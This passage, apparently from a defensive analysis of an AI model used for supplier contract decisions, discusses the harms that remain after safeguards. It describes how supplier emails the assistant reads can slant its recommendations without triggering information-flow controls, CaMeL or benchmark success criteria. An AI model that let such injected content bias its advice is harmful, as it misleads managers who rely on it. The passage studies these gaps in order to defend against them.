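The manager can then concentrate on the answers where a mistake could cost the most. For contract dates, the manager sees the clause and the list of amendments. For renewals above a set value, the manager makes a judgment before seeing the tool's answer. Each month, the company plants errors in both kinds of answer and adjusts the manager's workload if the share caught falls.

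### Harms that remain

Confidential information can still leave the company through the manager. If a draft to the supplier mentions the highest price the company would accept, the software's limits stop applying when the manager sends it. Colleagues can also learn confidential facts from a shared chat. Better labels on documents could reduce both problems, but only if people apply them correctly.

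Slanted advice is the largest remaining harm because none of the changes above removes its source. The assistant must read the supplier's emails to answer questions about them, and those emails can influence its answer. The tracking systems control what leaves the company and which tools run, so they would not block a slanted answer to a manager who is allowed to read it. CaMeL would protect the list of steps, but it would treat a biased summary like any other value the second model returns. Meta also says its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response.

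AgentDojo and AgentDyn count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as sending data or money. A recommendation that leans towards one supplier would usually not count, so the low attack rates in this research are weak evidence that agents resist attempts to slant their advice.

Tracking could still help the person who reads the answer. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing reviewers where data came from and whether it is trusted, but they leave the display's design to future work. In the renewal case, a note might show that three of the four sources came from the supplier. The manager could then repeat the question without the supplier's text and see whether the recommendation changes.

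That comparison can reveal slanted material among the sources, but it can't reveal a complaint that both searches missed. For large contracts, someone should search the complaints file without using the assistant.
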